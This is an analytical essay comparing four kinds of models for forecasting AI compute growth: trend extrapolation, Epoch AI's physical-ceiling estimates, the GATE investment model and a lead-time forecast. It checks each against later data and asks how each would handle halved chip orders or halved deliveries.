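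So far, the projection has been too low. It gave 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 megawatts for June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus data center had already reached 760,000 H100-equivalents by May 28, and that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, is at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. Part of the error comes from the study's table, which includes only about one year of growth for the 15 months after March 2025. Applying the study's 2.5-fold annual growth in performance to the full 15 months gives about 630,000. The comparison is also inexact because the study counts 16-bit performance and Epoch AI generally uses 8-bit.

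The largest single site has also grown faster than the study's trend, with the record doubling every seven months since August 2024 instead of every nine. This doesn't show whether developers' budgets or suppliers' output grew faster, because companies can also build a larger site by putting more of their existing chip supply in one place.

### Physical ceilings

A ceiling model estimates the largest training run that each physical input would allow, then uses the smallest estimate as the limit. In August 2024, Epoch AI used this method to estimate the limit for 2030.

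| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer's network of US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | Equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Minimum time to process each batch of data | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

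The latency limit exists because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the chips. A run of fixed length can therefore process only a limited number of batches.

Epoch AI estimated that the four limits together would allow training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4's training run, an increase that would take a little over four years at fourfold annual growth. The combined estimate is lower than the median for chips alone, 9 × 10^29, partly because a run has to fit within all four limits at once. If power and chips each had an independent 50% chance of allowing a given run, there would be a 25% chance that both allowed it.

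The power estimate starts with US data center capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. At 15% annual growth, this would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI expected non-AI uses to need 60 gigawatts, which leaves 30 for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run could use about 8 gigawatts. The result is sensitive to the total, since 100 gigawatts instead of 90 would give AI a third more power.

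The study leaves investment decisions out of its scope, but its supply estimates depend on them. It uses the growth plans of utilities and chip manufacturers, which are based on the orders those companies expect, so its upper limit on supply is partly a forecast of demand.

Epoch AI's simulations represent this connection as a correlation. Fast growth in GPU production tends to occur with fast growth in data center power, because large investments in one suggest large investments in the other. This is reasonable for a forecast, but it can mislead anyone estimating the effect of an intervention. A subsidy that doubled chip production, for example, would not by itself lead to more power plants. Another correlation seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasons that developers would train for longer if power were scarce, yet its simulations link longer training runs to faster growth in power.

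Chip supply has since grown about as fast as the study assumed. The study projected that the number of AI processor dies would grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year, which implies 1.9- to 2.9-fold annual growth in the computing capacity produced. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the study's projections, electric power was the first limit, followed by chips. So far, packaging and memory have more often limited total compute, although power could still become the main limit by 2030.

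The largest downward revision comes from data movement between chips, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates limits scaling beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the combined estimate from 2024. Developers could perhaps overcome this limit with much larger batches. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still concludes that the main trends could feasibly continue to 2030. It lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely reasons for a departure from these trends, but ceiling models include neither.

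### Spending that follows expected returns

An investment model calculates how much spending on AI would be worthwhile. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) does this for the world economy. In the model, a hypothetical planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, chip plants, data centers, research and other capital to maximize the present value of consumption. More compute lets AI do more of the work that people do now, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

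GATE measures effective compute, and the hardware cost of one effective operation a year is

1 / (H × S),

where H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware can perform and S is the efficiency of algorithms. A $30,000 H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so H starts at about 10^18. If I is annual spending on hardware research, then

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ.

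This has the same form as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation for algorithms. φ measures how quickly further improvements get harder, and θ measures the overall productivity of research. GATE uses another equation of this form for S and also includes adjustment costs, which make compute more expensive when the economy expands it quickly.

In one set of simulations described by Epoch AI, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 alone was $25 trillion. That is 50 times the $500 billion announced for four years of spending on Stargate, OpenAI's data center project.

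A rough calculation shows how a model can reach such a figure. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If spending $25 trillion brought forward the automation of all that work by more than five months, the gain would exceed the cost, ignoring discounting and the cost of running the AI. If the investment had only a 10% chance of success, it would have to bring automation forward by more than four years to be worthwhile.

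The $25 trillion is what a planner should spend under GATE's assumptions, not a forecast of what companies will spend. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation requires. The planner also counts benefits to everyone, whereas a developer counts only its own revenue and can go bankrupt. GATE has optional settings for uncertainty and for a planner who ignores some of the wider benefits of research, both of which would normally reduce investment.

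Epoch AI itself calls the $25 trillion prediction dubious and notes that GATE does not explicitly model steps that must happen in sequence, such as building a plant before filling it with equipment. It also acknowledges significant limitations, including the absence of technological progress outside AI. But Epoch AI took the investment result seriously enough to conclude that the world could be underinvesting in AI by more than Epoch AI had thought. It also warned that adding bottlenecks to make the model's predictions less extreme could amount to forcing a desired outcome. That concern is reasonable for speculative bottlenecks, but construction delays are well documented, and leaving them out also affects the result.

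GATE can't separate developers' decisions from chip supply, because the same planner buys the chips and builds the plants. So it has no case in which buyers order more chips than suppliers can make.

### Projects that take longer as they grow

Epoch AI's 2025 lead-time forecast assumes that investors fund one expansion at a time and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than committing trillions of dollars at once. Larger expansions have longer lead times, so investors also wait longer for results. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time.

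OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and its compute spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that value around 2035.

A simplified version of the model shows how adding a year to expansion time for each tenfold increase in scale can cause a delay of several years. In this version, OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time and finishes each expansion before starting the next. The first takes 12 months. Because 2.2-fold growth is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale, each expansion takes about four months longer than the one before. Reaching $1 trillion takes slightly more than five expansions, and the extra months add up.

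| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | When the stock reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Early 2032 |
| 8 months | Mid-2033 |
| 1 year | Late 2034 |

The middle rows matter because Epoch AI cautions that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase. Both figures are shorter than the one year its main forecast assumes, and even eight months would cut the delay by about a third.

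The assumption that investors wait is at least as important. If OpenAI kept ordering expansions on the original schedule without waiting for results, only the extra lead time of the last one would delay the trillion-dollar stock, by about 1.8 years instead of four. Anthropic and OpenAI have made commitments many times larger than their revenue at the time, so neither company waits for full results before ordering more. But lenders may force them to wait, and some had begun to do so by the autumn of 2026.

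Epoch AI mentions several other ways the delay could be shorter. Better tests of economic usefulness could tell investors what to expect before a model is deployed. Companies could apply for permits before they have funding. Construction can also go faster than usual, as when xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days instead of one to two years. Large data centers may also cause less delay than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI (2025) reported in November of that year that a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less to build, the low end of the forecast's two to three years for very large sites. However, the forecast leaves out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough construction and factory workers.

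The forecast covers all of a developer's compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave them a larger share of existing chips.

### Two predictions of a slowdown

In 2022 CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in AI's use of compute would soon slow and might already have begun to. It gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET acknowledged that experts might disagree about which was most pressing, but thought it "almost certain" that developers couldn't overcome all three well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace.

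Training compute kept growing at about the same pace after 2020. CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012. That is growth of about 5.3-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

CSET's assumption that rising costs would slow compute growth failed most clearly. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave developers revenue and investors a reason to fund much larger budgets. Engineers also managed to train across far more processors, including more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. Chips were scarce, as CSET said, but suppliers responded to higher demand by sharply increasing sales in 2023, so scarcity did not prevent rapid growth.

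Developers also had room to enlarge individual training runs in 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems could perform about ten times as many operations a second as the largest training runs needed. Not all of that extra capacity was idle, because developers used much of their hardware for other work.

CSET's prediction about methods was more accurate. CSET expected developers to rely more on efficient algorithms, as OpenAI later did when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Developers' total compute kept growing as they adopted better methods.

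The 2025 lead-time forecast has also been too low so far. It started from 2.2-fold growth, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Chip sales showed no clear slowdown.

These figures are stronger evidence against the starting growth rate than against the claim that longer lead times slow growth. In the simplified version above, longer lead times would have left OpenAI's compute stock only about 7% smaller by November 2026 than it would have been with steady growth of 2.2-fold a year, a difference far too small to detect. By mid-2028, the difference would be almost 40%. If OpenAI's compute is still growing threefold a year then, the claim about lead times will be much harder to defend.

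### Halving orders and halving deliveries

We can compare the four models by asking what would happen after two shocks. In one, developers and cloud companies halve their chip orders for a year. In the other, suppliers deliver only half the chips they had planned for that year. Suppose buyers had wanted 150 units and suppliers could have made 100. Halving orders to 75 would reduce deliveries from 100 to 75, or by 25%, while halving planned deliveries would reduce them to 50.

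Trend extrapolation can't predict either result. An analyst could halve the starting value of the compute stock, which at 2.5-fold annual growth would delay every later value by nine months. But this assumes that the shock leaves the growth rate unchanged, and the analyst needs to find out whether it does.

A ceiling model has no term for chip orders, so halving them doesn't change its estimate of the largest feasible training run, even if nobody buys enough chips for a run that large. The model can account for a fall in deliveries, at least in the first year. For example, if the world has 3 units of compute and suppliers add 2.5 instead of a planned 5, the stock at the end of the year is 5.5 units instead of 8, a 31% reduction.

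The effect on the stock over five years depends on what the modeler assumes about later deliveries. If deliveries return to the original plan and keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the 2.5 units missed in the first year reduce the stock at the end of the fifth year by less than 1%. If the first year's failure also halves every later delivery, the stock is about 50% smaller. A ceiling model can calculate both results but provides no basis for choosing between them, because it takes suppliers' plans as given.

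GATE could represent halved orders as a limit on spending and failed deliveries as a higher cost of expansion. In both cases, the planner would try to catch up afterwards, but adjustment costs would make it more expensive to catch up quickly. These representations are more useful over five years than over one, because GATE has no explicit construction delays. GATE also has only one buyer, so it can't show another buyer taking chips that a developer has given up.

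The lead-time model works best for a single developer that halves its purchases. If OpenAI had been about to expand its stock from $15 billion to $33 billion but bought only half the addition, it would have had $24 billion. At 2.2-fold growth a year, it would be about five months behind. A failed delivery would have a similar effect, because investors would have to wait longer for results. But the model doesn't show whether suppliers would build more or fewer plants afterwards.

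| Model | Orders halved, after 1 year | Orders halved, after 5 years | Deliveries halved, after 1 year | Deliveries halved, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | No | No | No | No |
| Ceiling | No | No | Yes, for the largest feasible run | Only if later supply is assumed |
| Investment | Poorly | Partly, as a limit on spending | Poorly | Partly, as a higher cost of expansion |
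| Lead-time | Yes, for one developer | Partly, without suppliers' response | Partly, as a longer delay | Partly, without suppliers' response |

None of the four is enough to fully answer either question over five years, because none has separate terms for orders and production capacity, with capacity depending on earlier orders. Chip deliveries would fall in the first year after either shock, but because of that dependence, by the fifth year they could be below the original plan if orders had fallen and above it if supply had failed. Suppliers who lose half their orders may cancel plants that would have opened in the fourth or fifth year, leaving less capacity when demand recovers. If deliveries fail while demand stays high, prices rise and buyers offer to pay for new production lines, so suppliers may end up with more capacity than they had planned.
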